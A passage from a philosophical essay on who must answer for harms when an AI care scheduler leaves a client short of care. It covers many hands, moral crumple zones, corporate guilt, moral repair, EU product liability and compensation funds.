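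With AI, a great many people meet Kiener's conditions. He imagines a self-driving car whose software makes it speed up because its sensors mistake a gap in the fog for clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone, so the engineer and the owner must both answer for it. Testers, regulators and interface designers may have to answer too. Adding people does not reduce what each must answer for, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, or give the victim reason to approach somebody else first, but it does not remove the obligation.

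With so many people answerable, victims cannot in practice hold them all to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that one of them can resolve this dilemma by volunteering to answer. The philosopher David Enoch had already argued that the lorry driver can and should make himself responsible by declaring that he is, and critics objected that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener replies that it doesn't have to, because the volunteer was already answerable. Volunteering lets the victims hold that person answerable without injustice.

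But the right person may not volunteer. A conscientious junior support worker might write to Cora while the executive who approved the product stays silent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, rely less on volunteers because they assign duties before anything goes wrong. In their example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, and by declining meetings it gradually cuts a student off from supervision. Checking every refusal would have defeated the agent's purpose, but she must answer for whether her instructions protected what her job required her to protect, and whether she reviewed and revised them. The organisation that deploys the agent must appoint a competent overseer, and the provider must supply a system that people can oversee. If nobody can oversee it properly,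 they should delay deployment.

### Thousands of contributors

Suppose that 2,000 people contributed to the scheduler, including workers who labelled old care records for its training data. If each spent an hour answering each of the 300 clients who go short of care in a year, that would take 600,000 hours, the equivalent of more than 300 full-time jobs, and Cora would receive 2,000 letters. Kiener can accept this, since the figures illustrate the dilemma he describes. It is harder to say whether somebody who labelled 50 records out of a million has anything to answer for.

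Kiener says that even a tiny contribution counts, but neither of the two kinds of shared causation he relies on fits the labeller. In one, each cause would have been enough alone, as when two assassins each fire a fatal shot. In the other, every cause was necessary, as with the software and the tyres. The labeller's 50 records could not have produced Cora's schedule alone, and the schedule would almost certainly have been the same without them. Kiener could broaden his idea of a cause to cover anyone whose work was one of the many contributions that produced the result. He would then have to show that the labeller had an obligation to guard against missed care. He assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system shares such a general obligation, which is hard to believe of someone paid by the record who did not know what the labels were for.

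Goetze's account deals with the labeller more easily, because a weak entanglement gives her a reason to respond but doesn't oblige her to. But if the scheduler is a small part of working life for all 2,000 people, each of them may have a reason to write to Cora without any of them being obliged to.

The number of people involved is therefore a good excuse for most of those who worked on the system, but a poor one for those with a specific duty to think about clients like Cora. Somebody at the developer chose the scheduler's objective, somebody approved its release, and somebody at the agency decided to buy it. There may be half a dozen such people, few enough for Cora to get an answer from them. Whether the company itself owes her something is a separate question.

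### Duties and self-image

Goetze's link between duty and identity has an awkward consequence. Suppose two engineers wrote equal shares of the scheduler's code, and one sees it as her life's work while the other sees it as a way to pay the rent. If their duties depend on how they see themselves, the devoted engineer owes Cora more, and her colleague can reduce what he owes by caring less.

The example of the parents suggests a better reading. A father who takes no interest in being a father has the same duty to clean up the gravy, and his indifference counts against him. Baum and colleagues say explicitly that such obligations come with a person's position, and a bored engineer has the same position as a devoted one. Kiener's account avoids the problem for the same reason.

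However, a role can settle what someone owes only if people roughly agree on what the role involves, as they do for parents and doctors. There is less agreement about roles in computing. Goetze observes that a member expelled from a professional computing association can keep working in the field, whereas a finding of malpractice can end a doctor's career. "Developer" may therefore be too vague a role to show what an engineer owes a client he has never met. A contract that names the person who must explain the scheduler's rules would make the role more definite.

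Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed 46 experts who develop, deploy or regulate autonomous vehicles, and report that the experts see humans as ultimately responsible for how the vehicles behave in collisions. But it is easier to agree that humans are responsible than to accept responsibility oneself. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision that a human reviewer made with AI help, and rated both how far the decision was the reviewer's own and how responsible the reviewer was for the bad outcome. The two ratings were associated, but the scenarios also differed in how much authority the reviewer kept, so the experiment cannot show that a sense of ownership matters separately from authority.

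### From accidents to justified choices

Neither the lorry driver nor the parents wanted what happened. The developer, by contrast, intended the scheduler to concentrate any shortfall in hours on one client. Goetze and Kiener designed their accounts mainly for harms that nobody planned, so they may not apply to Cora.

Kiener's argument fits Cora's case better than the case he wrote it for. Gardner argued that a reason survives even when someone was justified in not acting on it. The lorry driver did act on his reason to be careful, so Kiener has to stretch the idea of not conforming to a reason to cover a driver who took every precaution and failed. The idea applies to the agency without stretching, because the agency had a reason to give Cora 25 hours and gave her 15. The next best thing is to explain why and make up what it can. Shoemaker's objection also loses its force, because the schedule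 reflects somebody's judgement. The agency can say that it would make the same choice again and explain why.

The answer Cora gets has to change, because "It was beyond our control" would be true of a freak accident but misleading about a rule that worked as its designers intended. She should be told that someone decided one large shortfall was better than three smaller ones.

Causation is more complicated because the scheduler withheld care from Cora rather than injuring her, and Kiener sets aside the question of when people are responsible for omissions. The usual answer is that they are responsible when they had undertaken to act, as the agency did when it accepted Cora as a client. Under Kiener's treatment of backup causes, the person who actually caused a harm is answerable for it, and someone who would otherwise have caused it is not. The developer therefore cannot excuse itself by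 pointing out that a human planner would have cut Cora's hours too.

Goetze's account needs more adjustment. The developer chose the objective openly, so there is little doubt whose agency it expresses, and the developer can answer for it as its own decision. The duties also differ from a wrongdoer's. Suppose the child had broken a neighbour's window to escape a fire. The parents would explain what happened and probably pay for the glass, but they would not apologise as they did for the gravy. A developer who takes responsibility for a justified rule should likewise explain it and help with repair without confessing to a mistake.

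People can feel responsible even for harms that were justified. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* discusses moral injury, a lasting distress that can follow a person's part in a death, even a justified or blameless one, and reports that it affects 12 to 18 per cent of returning US troops. This distress shows that a good justification often fails to put people's minds at rest, but it doesn't establish what they owe anyone, since some may be tormented by deaths they are not answerable for.

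### The operator who absorbs the blame

In practice, responsibility often goes to whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for human operators who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. They protect the technology's reputation the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off the remaining backup pumps, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error". But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite knowing that a pipe was causing trouble.

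The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg followed a similar pattern. The software misclassified her, and the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. The driver may have been looking at her phone, but Elish's concept applies even to an operator who is partly at fault, as long as she takes more of the blame than her share of the control would justify.

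Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could tell something was wrong only when patients felt pain, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator more easily becomes a crumple zone when a dramatic accident makes the news before anyone has investigated it.

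Decision-support software puts more people at risk of this. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot and who takes the blame when she misses a dangerous recommendation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who approves a casualty's triage category with no way to check it. The coordinator who has thirty seconds to approve Cora's schedule is in much the same position.

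This creates a problem for strict answerability. The coordinator meets Kiener's conditions because she contributed to the shortfall and has a duty to look out for clients, and she is also the easiest person for Cora to find. Kiener can reply that answering is not admitting fault. If the coordinator says that she had thirty seconds and no power to change the schedule, she has answered fully, and Cora knows to take her complaint to the manager. This reply works as long as people distinguish answering for a harm from being to blame for it, but experiments suggest that they often don't.

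### Guilt and the nearest human

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people one of five versions of a crash. In each, a car had driven itself well for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and told the driver to take over at once, but the driver did not. Some drivers had been paying attention, some had been using the entertainment system, and others had let their minds wander. Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness on a 100-point scale, and thought that less aware drivers were less able to take control. But a driver's perceived ability did not significantly affect how responsible participants held them. Daydreaming counted against drivers about as much as reading the news. Participants rated the car about 65 points lower than the driver for responsibility,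 and the manufacturer about 56 points lower.

People can also be held responsible when they have no driving to do. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, comparing the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three controlled the vehicle, and each vehicle caused the same injury to a pedestrian. Participants held the occupants of both driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They expected these occupants to foresee what using such a car might lead to, though they did not think the occupants had more control. Part of the explanation may be that an ordinary taxi has a driver to hold responsible.

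The evidence is more mixed when a human and a machine work side by side. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to a team member whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was human, although the teams had identical tasks. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the first two studies, people blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. Supervising a machine may therefore expose people to more blame than working independently of one, but that would not explain the result for teams with identical tasks.

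*Guilt Without Fault* (Aguiar, Hannikainen and Aguilar Barriga, 2022) examines guilt more directly, in three studies of accidents involving conventional and autonomous cars. Judgements of responsibility were more closely associated with expressions of guilt than with sadness, remorse or anger. Participants generally agreed that people should not feel guilty about what they cannot control, and said that the occupants of an autonomous car should not feel guilty after an accident, but still attributed guilt to those occupants. In the last study, they also saw an autonomous car's passengers as more legally liable than a conventional car's passengers or even its driver, especially after the researchers prompted them to think about the passengers' guilt.

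These judgements are about imaginary people and do not measure how guilty a real passenger would feel. Still, the effect of the prompt is worrying for anyone who takes responsibility without fault. If observers treat guilty feelings as a sign of liability, they may blame a conscientious person who expresses guilt and spare a colder colleague.

### When regret falls on the wrong person

Agent-regret can be misplaced too, but in a different way from blame. Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* describes Darin Strauss, who at 18 hit and killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car. The police found him not at fault, and he did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades because he had killed someone. His guilt may have been excessive, but it rested on a true belief about what he had done.

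The carer who visits Cora on Monday has to tell her about the new hours. If the carer goes home thinking "I cut Cora's care", her regret rests on a mistake that needs correcting. If she thinks "I left at noon, and Cora could not get to the bath alone", she is right, and telling her that the computer decided will not help. That thought is part of doing the job attentively, though it gives her no reason to see the shortfall as her own failing.

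Regret can also fall too heavily on one person even when everything she believes is true. The developer's product manager sees a count of 300 shortfalls and the council's budget officer sees a line in a spreadsheet, while the carer sees an uneaten lunch. If she is the only one who feels regret, she has become a crumple zone for it, even though nobody has blamed her. Kotaskova, Azzamova, Paul and colleagues (2026) make a related point about car crashes, where guilt and bureaucracy can turn a failure of the whole system into a story about one person's fault. In home care, managers could correct some of the imbalance by telling the carer who made which decision, and by asking the product manager and the budget officer to read what Cora says about her week.

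### What each of them owes Cora

The agency should answer first because Cora is its client. A named manager should tell her about the cut before the first missed visit, explain it, and arrange to make up her hours when the schedule allows. Where the agency doesn't have answers, the manager must get them from the developer and the council. The agency also owes its coordinator enough time and authority to question a schedule. If it won't provide them, it should stop treating the coordinator's approval as a safeguard.

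The developer owes an explanation of its rule. The rule is defensible, but Cora may reasonably prefer the proportional cut, which would have left her with about 21 hours. Someone at the company should be able to say why it decided against that option. The company could give the agency an explanation in plain language and answer the questions that come back, and need not write to every client. Because the developer can change the software, it also has a duty to consider improvements, such as a tie-break that takes into account who went short last time.

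The council has to explain why there were only 60 hours. If it protected respite care for disabled children, it can say so, and Cora can judge whether that was a good reason. Some councils might run a scheduler themselves, and they would then take on the agency's duties as well as their own.

On Kiener's account, the carer is not answerable for the cut, because she did not make or approve it. She is answerable for what she does in the remaining 15 hours, and she owes Cora the truth about them. She can say she is sorry Cora has lost the time without apologising as if she had cut it herself. If Cora is angry, the carer should pass her complaint to the manager, which she can do only if the agency has given her the manager's name and number. If Cora falls on Thursday afternoon, during an hour the schedule no longer covers, the inquiry should start with that manager, not with the last person who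 saw her.

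## Whether an institution can carry the remainder

The manager who owes Cora an explanation may change jobs before she gives it. Her successor had no part in cutting Cora's hours, but Cora can still ring the agency and expect an answer, because the agency took her on as a client. States also outlast their officials. When Kevin Rudd apologised to Indigenous Australians in 2008 for the forced removal of their children, he had been prime minister for about ten weeks, and the policies had ended decades earlier.

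An institution might therefore carry parts of the remainder that no individual can. But "the agency" may be only a convenient name for the people who work there, in which case it cannot owe Cora anything they don't owe her themselves.

### What makes a group an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, calls something an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. The home-care agency fits this definition because it has records of what its clients need, a goal of keeping them safe, and staff who act accordingly. List means "beliefs" and "goals" literally. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by ascribing beliefs and goals to them. If they cannot do without these ascriptions, he argues, there is provisional reason to think the beliefs and goals are real. Nobody needs to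 ascribe a goal to the pedestrians on a street as a group, so they do not form an agent.

A dog is an agent in this sense, so responsibility requires more than agency. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, summarises the philosopher Philip Pettit's three conditions for a group to be responsible. The group must face choices that can do good or harm, have the understanding and evidence to judge them, and have enough control to act on its judgement. Companies can meet these conditions through voting rules, compliance departments and ethics committees. Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back.

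The agency's views may differ from its directors' views. Suppose its three directors vote on whether it still owes Cora her ten hours, and on each step of the argument that it does.

| | Cora needs 25 hours | Taking her on was a promise to meet her need | A shortage does not cancel the promise | The agency still owes her ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Elsie | Yes | No | Yes | No |
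| Farah | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each step but a majority also rejects the conclusion, so the board's majority views are inconsistent. If the board votes only on the steps and accepts what follows from them, the agency will hold that it owes Cora ten hours, although no director believes this. List and Pettit have shown more generally that a group may end up with inconsistent views if it settles each issue by a separate majority vote. List adds that when a group acts on a view that none of its members share, it may be implausible to hold the members responsible for what the group does.

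### Shares that do not add up

Pettit's case for holding groups responsible draws on the capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but the legal proceedings that followed held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. If one person had run the ferry as the company did, that person would have been gravely at fault, but each employee was responsible for only a smaller lapse. Pettit and List conclude that the company should answer for the responsibility left over after its members have answered for their shares.

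A shortfall in responsibility is not enough to make a group responsible. List points out that a hurricane does not become responsible for its damage just because nobody else is, so a group has to meet the conditions for responsibility first. He also holds individuals responsible for their own roles, whether they knowingly carried out the group's decisions, authorised them or designed the organisation. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses the same reasoning to support corporate liability in civil and even criminal law.

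Pettit's argument requires only that the company ran its ships in a seriously wrong way and that no individual was responsible for all of it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on shares of responsibility falling short of a total, which is an odd idea given Kiener's point that responsibility is not a fixed amount.

In Cora's basic case there is no missing blame for the agency to take on. But if one person had both set the budget at 60 hours and promised the clients 70, she would probably have been at fault. When a council makes one decision and an agency the other, each decision may be defensible. Pettit's remedy does not help, because the council and the agency have no shared board or way of deciding, so together they are not an agent. They could change this by setting up a joint body to decide how many clients the budget can support.

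The agency still has its own undertaking to Cora, since none of its employees personally promised her 25 hours a week.

### Guilt that nobody feels

Owing something is different from feeling regret. Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* that if companies can have their own beliefs and goals, they can also have an equivalent of guilt. On their account, a guilty person believes she is to blame for something bad, keeps her attention on it, is sad or angry with herself, accepts criticism, makes amends and tries to change. She reacts this way because she sees that she did wrong, without first calculating whether it will benefit her.

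Their example is Acme, an invented chemicals company. A competitor accuses it of polluting a river, and a quick internal investigation suggests the accusation may be right. The board votes that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and starts assessing the damage so that it can clean up. The directors and staff may privately think the accusation is false, but they carry out the policy anyway, as they would a plan to launch a product they disliked.

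An obvious objection is that guilt is a feeling, and Acme feels nothing. Björnsson and Hess reply that moral agency requires only what guilt does, such as keeping attention on the wrong and prompting amends. A company's policies, training and promotions can do this. The objector may add that guilt has to hurt, because an angry victim wants the offender to be pained by what it did. Björnsson and Hess answer that a company trying to change its values comes into conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments, and that it is motivated to avoid this disruption much as people avoid pain.

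The answer about pain is the weakest part of the argument. A large company can rewrite its safety rules with little disruption, and if the change goes badly, it is the reprimanded managers who suffer. LeBar (2019), discussing Björnsson and Hess, points out that the collective itself must have the relevant capacities, so the managers' distress cannot count as the company's. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, calls the result a paradox, because corporations can act in blameworthy ways but lack the capacities needed to be angrily blamed. He thinks the paradox disappears once people recognise more than one kind of responsibility.

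Guilt would be the wrong reaction to Cora's short week anyway, since the agency was not at fault. The agency needs a counterpart of agent-regret, which would start by acknowledging that it left a client ten hours short and would lead staff to write to her and restore the hours. One could test whether this is more than public relations by checking whether the agency does the same for a client who has no relatives, never complains and will never come to an inspector's notice. If it does, the agency has a policy that does much of what agent-regret does for a person and can remain in place when the manager leaves, although the agency still lacks the feeling. The policy also could not make amends on the lorry driver's behalf, if Williams is right that he has to do so himself.

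### From companies to machines

If votes and job descriptions can serve the function of guilt without any feeling, it is hard to see why software could not. Björnsson and Hess raise the issue of AI at the end of their article but leave it open. List describes group agents as AI systems that run on people rather than electronics, and he sees no barrier in principle to an electronic system that is fit to be held responsible.

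Accepting corporate guilt therefore makes it difficult to rule out machine guilt, but it does not show that any existing machine has it. Acme can take a position on its own responsibility, investigate the cause and change its priorities. The home-care scheduler can do none of these things, and Arkin's robot, which lost the use of its weapons as its guilt variable rose, could do only a small part of them.

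Courtenage replies that companies differ from machines because companies contain people. A machine acts on beliefs and desires that its designers fixed, so it resembles a secretly manipulated person, and manipulation excuses a person from responsibility. Founders design companies too, but a company's choices depend on members who can choose freely. Courtenage allows that a machine might be responsible if its designers influenced it only weakly.

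The comparison with manipulation is debatable, since parents and schools shape people's desires and that doesn't excuse what those people do. Björnsson and Hess also can't rely much on the members' freedom, because the employees in their account mostly follow policies whatever they think of them. But employees can refuse. If the agency's policy is to tell Cora nothing, a coordinator can object at a meeting, resign or ring her anyway. Employees can also take in what she says about her week, even if the company cannot.

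List considers a similar reply, that a company responds to reasons only because its members do. He answers that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, and that a machine might do so by another mechanism. Suppose the agency replaces its staff one at a time with software that writes the letters, hears complaints and restores lost hours. Partway through, it would be what the Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* calls a mixed group, with both human and AI members. On a strictly functional view, nothing need be lost when the last employee goes. Anyone who thinks Cora has lost something by then should say that corporate regret was worth having only because there were people in the company to take part in it. That view avoids attributing guilt to machines, but it gives up Björnsson and Hess's claim that the company's guilt is independent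 of its members' guilt.

List proposes that, for now, regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible, or if legal representatives take full responsibility for it, with assets or insurance to pay for harm. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on the proposal, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability can fill a gap only where there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The agency's undertaking to Cora is such a reason. An insurer could contract to pay for her lost hours, but that would not make the insurer the one that left her without care.

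Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to the problem of many hands and collective agency. If so, people may be able to address most of it by making institutions more accountable, without first settling whether machines can be responsible.

### Moral repair

Institutions often respond to a harmful algorithm by switching it off or reversing its decisions. Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, argue that this is not enough. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades, then abandoned the results after protests. Wong and Rieder examine the lasting effects on students and teachers in Bangladesh. They call what remains after such a reversal an algorithmic imprint, a term from earlier work by Upol Ehsan and colleagues. They also criticise AI ethics for focusing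 on preventing harm and neglecting people who have already suffered it.

Wong and Rieder propose moral repair, an idea from the philosopher Margaret Walker's 2006 book of that name. Repair means restoring relations between people after a wrong, as well as compensating for a loss. It involves identifying those responsible, including whoever authorised the system, and getting them to acknowledge and address the harm. The community also has to reaffirm the standards that the harm put in doubt and restore people's confidence that others will keep to them. Victims need grounds for hope that those who uphold the standards deserve trust. The two sides also need to reconnect, which Wong and Rieder accept may be difficult after a serious injury.

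Walker was writing about wrongdoing, so some of this has to be adapted to Cora's case. The agency has no fault to confess, but it can say publicly how many clients went short that year, without naming her. It cannot honestly promise that nobody will go short again, because the scheduler's developer expects about 300 such cases a year across all the agencies that use it. But the agency can tell Cora what it has asked the council for.

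Reaffirming standards matters because the easiest way for an agency to get rid of a shortfall is to reassess Cora and record that she needs only 15 hours. Next week's schedule would then leave nobody below their threshold, and the council would see no reason to pay for more hours. An agency that takes repair seriously keeps the figure at 25 until her needs change.

An institution's apology can also be empty. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company is sincere when it means its words to express certain values and those values guide what it says or does. By this test, the agency's apology to Cora is sincere if its concern for her care affects how it plans next month's hours.

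### What product law covers

Companies sometimes avoid apologising because they fear a court will treat an apology as an admission of negligence. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology does not by itself count as one. Whether a court would order anyone to pay Cora is a separate question, and the European Union's rules on this are about to change.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless, and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026, a date changed from 9 December by the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Member states have to write the directive into national law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules cover apps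 and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, however, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that the government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

Suppose Cora lives in a country where the new rules apply and the scheduler went on sale after the deadline. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work, but it does not cover her missing hours in themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. But if Cora falls while washing alone and breaks her hip, she has an injury to claim for.

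She would then have to show that the scheduler was defective, meaning that it did not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. In the version where the scheduler relies on her brother's old address, she has a good case. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume one as long as she shows that it is likely, though the developer can rebut the presumption. The agency's failure to update its records would not reduce the developer's liability to her. To avoid liability, the developer would have to prove more than that it took reasonable care, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. People could therefore receive compensation under the directive for many of the harms that remain when nobody was negligent.

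It probably gives Cora nothing for her broken hip in the basic case, where the scheduler did what its makers intended. Her lawyer could point out that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. But the scheduler kept two of three clients safe, which is as much as 60 hours allow, so it didn't fail the way a smoke alarm does when it stays silent during a fire. A pedestrian would face the same problem if a self-driving car hit her because every other path would have killed more people.

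The directive usually doesn't cover the agency either, unless the agency developed the scheduler, put its own name on it or substantially modified it. Cora could still sue the agency under national law, for instance if her contract guaranteed 25 hours.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would not have closed this gap either. It would have made it easier for victims to bring claims based on fault, and in Cora's basic case there is no fault to prove. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right said that Europe needed less regulation. Part of the argument concerns harm that AI agents do during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The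 product rules are weak here because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it had not yet put the product on sale or into use.

### Funds that need no defect

List suggests strict liability for the owners or operators of AI systems that cannot be responsible themselves. The owners or operators would pay for any harm the system does, even if nobody proves they were at fault, and would probably buy insurance. This rule would apply to the agency, but Cora might still have to show that the scheduler harmed her, and the agency could answer that the shortage did.

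A no-fault fund can avoid that dispute by paying whenever a defined loss occurs. Under the product directive, member states may use compensation schemes when no liable company exists or can pay, but only for harm from defective products. The US fund for vaccine injuries, which has operated since 1988, is broader. It is financed by a tax on each dose, and claimants do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective. Some people will have a bad reaction to a vaccine that works as intended, much as some clients will go short even when a scheduler works as intended.

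| Who would pay Cora | Scheduler's mistake, broken hip | Best available schedule, broken hip | Best available schedule, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, under the product directive | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Agency, under strict liability for operators | Yes | Only if the scheduler, and not the shortage, counts as the cause | Only if lost care counts as harm |
| Fund for defective products | Only if no liable company can pay | No | No |
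| Fund for clients left below their thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fund for clients below their thresholds need not be expensive. If an hour of care costs £25 and each of the 300 clients who go short in a year loses ten hours, paying for all the lost hours would cost £75,000, or £7.50 for each of the 10,000 schedules. Payments for injuries such as Cora's hip would be extra.

The same figures show that an institution can do much more to prevent shortages. Keeping ten spare hours a week at every agency would cost £2.5 million a year. But fewer than six of the roughly 190 agencies are short in an average week, so they could share a pool of relief carers. A pool of 100 hours a week would cost £130,000 a year. If shortages struck agencies independently, the pool would cover every shortage in about 97 weeks out of 100, and the number of clients who go short would fall from about 300 a year to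 about three. In practice, it would cover less, because flu affects many agencies at once and a carer in one town cannot easily reach a client in another. Several regional pools would cost more.

Neither a planner nor a single agency could set up such a pool. Marcus's advice to arrange institutions so that conflicts arise less often therefore applies here to councils and groups of agencies. Their duty to prevent shortfalls grows stronger once they know the figures. A fund can weaken the pressure on them, because a council that pays £75,000 a year in compensation may come to see the shortfalls as already paid for. Charging the fund's costs to the bodies that decide how many hours are available, with higher charges where clients go short more often, would give those bodies a reason to reduce the number of shortfalls.

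### Whether payment can stand in for acknowledgement

Suppose a fund sends Cora £250 for her ten hours, with a reference number and no explanation. She may well be glad of the money, which she could use to pay a neighbour to help her wash. If she had to choose between it and a thoughtful letter, she might sensibly take the money. Philosophers who stress acknowledgement should not assume it always matters most to the person who lost out.

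But Cora can't learn from the payment why she went short, whether it will happen again or whether anyone at the agency knows. Wong and Rieder list compensation alongside admissions, apologies and assurances because each does something different. A payment can also make acknowledgement less likely. If Cora has to sign a settlement that closes the matter, as companies often ask people to do, she gives up her claim to an answer as well as her claim to money.

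Money can also support an acknowledgement. If the agency writes that it takes her lost hours seriously but offers nothing, she has reason to doubt it. An offer that costs the agency money is evidence that it means what it says. That evidence is weaker when an insurer pays, since the agency may bear little of the expense. A fund could keep the acknowledgement and the payment together by requiring the agency to write to each client before the fund pays, and by paying even if the client replies with a complaint.

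## Whether the remainder may be left with no one

If the agency answers Cora properly, a manager has to read her file, ring her, listen to how her week went and perhaps lose sleep over it. Danaher thinks society should sometimes spare people this burden by letting machines make tragic choices, without looking for a human to take responsibility. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), holds that somebody must bear the weight of a life-altering decision, even a correct one, out of respect for the person it affects.

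### Three ways of living with a tragic choice

Danaher thinks tragic choices are common for two reasons. People value things that no single scale can measure, such as freedom and health. Each person is also unique, so helping one does not settle what somebody owes another. Someone who gives money to a charity that treats parasitic worms instead of a local homelessness charity may be sure that she chose the better cause, but the homeless people still go without her help. For readers who doubt that values conflict so deeply, Danaher offers the weaker premise that these conflicts weigh on people's minds even if they only seem real or people are unsure about them.

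He describes three ways of coping. The first is illusionism, in which people persuade themselves that nothing tragic happened. A planner might decide that Cora never needed 25 hours. This belief keeps the planner cheerful and lets her work on next week's schedule, whereas someone who dwelt on every regret might never finish one. But the belief is false, and she could lose it after one phone call from Cora.

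People can also delegate the choice. Two farmers who want to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair can go to an arbitrator. Danaher borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's point that an arbitrator who merely told them to divide it fairly would be handing the problem back. But delegation shifts the burden to somebody else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatising posts so that users don't have to. People who delegate too often may also lose the ability to make hard choices themselves.

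Danaher calls the remaining strategy responsibilisation, which means making the choice and living with it. This is honest and develops moral judgement, but it also exposes people to guilt and to blame from anyone who would have chosen differently.

Machines change the balance because they can take over a tragic choice without suffering. Danaher argues that people get the full benefit only if they accept beforehand that no human has a duty to make the choice or bear its moral burden. If they look for a responsible human afterwards, the burden falls on people again.

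Danaher defends delegation only for tragic choices, and says only that it is sometimes better. People must have good reason to think that the system is reliable and takes account of the competing claims, and they must still make enough hard choices themselves to stay good at them. The argument would not apply to a machine that could suffer.

### How heavy the burden is

The best evidence about this burden comes from clinicians during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Factors Related to Self-Reported Distress Experienced by Physicians* (Chou, Abramson and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 164 doctors in New York State about their first COVID-19 triage decisions. Their average distress was 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about one in five chose 9 or 10.

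People can feel distress even when they think they chose correctly. In *Moral distress and injury in the public health professional workforce*, Bow, Schröder-Bäck and colleagues (2023) surveyed 629 public health professionals, mostly in the UK. Since the start of the pandemic, 38 per cent had felt distress over doing something they judged morally right. Of these, 15 per cent had taken time off work or sought therapeutic help because of it.

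Other surveys found less distress. In *A national study of moral distress among U.S. internal medicine physicians*, 810 doctors reported an average score of 2.4 for the previous two weeks, and about one in eight scored 6 or more. Yet 74 per cent had seen a lack of resources compromise care during their organisation's worst fortnight, which may have been over by the time of the survey. *Moral distress and ethical climate in intensive care medicine during COVID-19* found that Dutch intensive care nurses and doctors were less distressed during the pandemic than a comparison group had been a year earlier. Low response rates make all these averages uncertain. Only about 10 per cent of the clinicians invited to the New York survey replied, and the most upset may have been more or less likely to answer than others.

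It is also unclear how much delegation would help. Doctors who follow a guideline delegate part of the decision, but they still have to carry it out. Chou and colleagues found severe distress in 20 per cent of doctors who had guidelines for allocating resources and 22 per cent of those who had none, a difference that could easily be chance. Conflict with core values mattered much more. Of the doctors who said their decision went against theirs, 57 per cent were severely distressed, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

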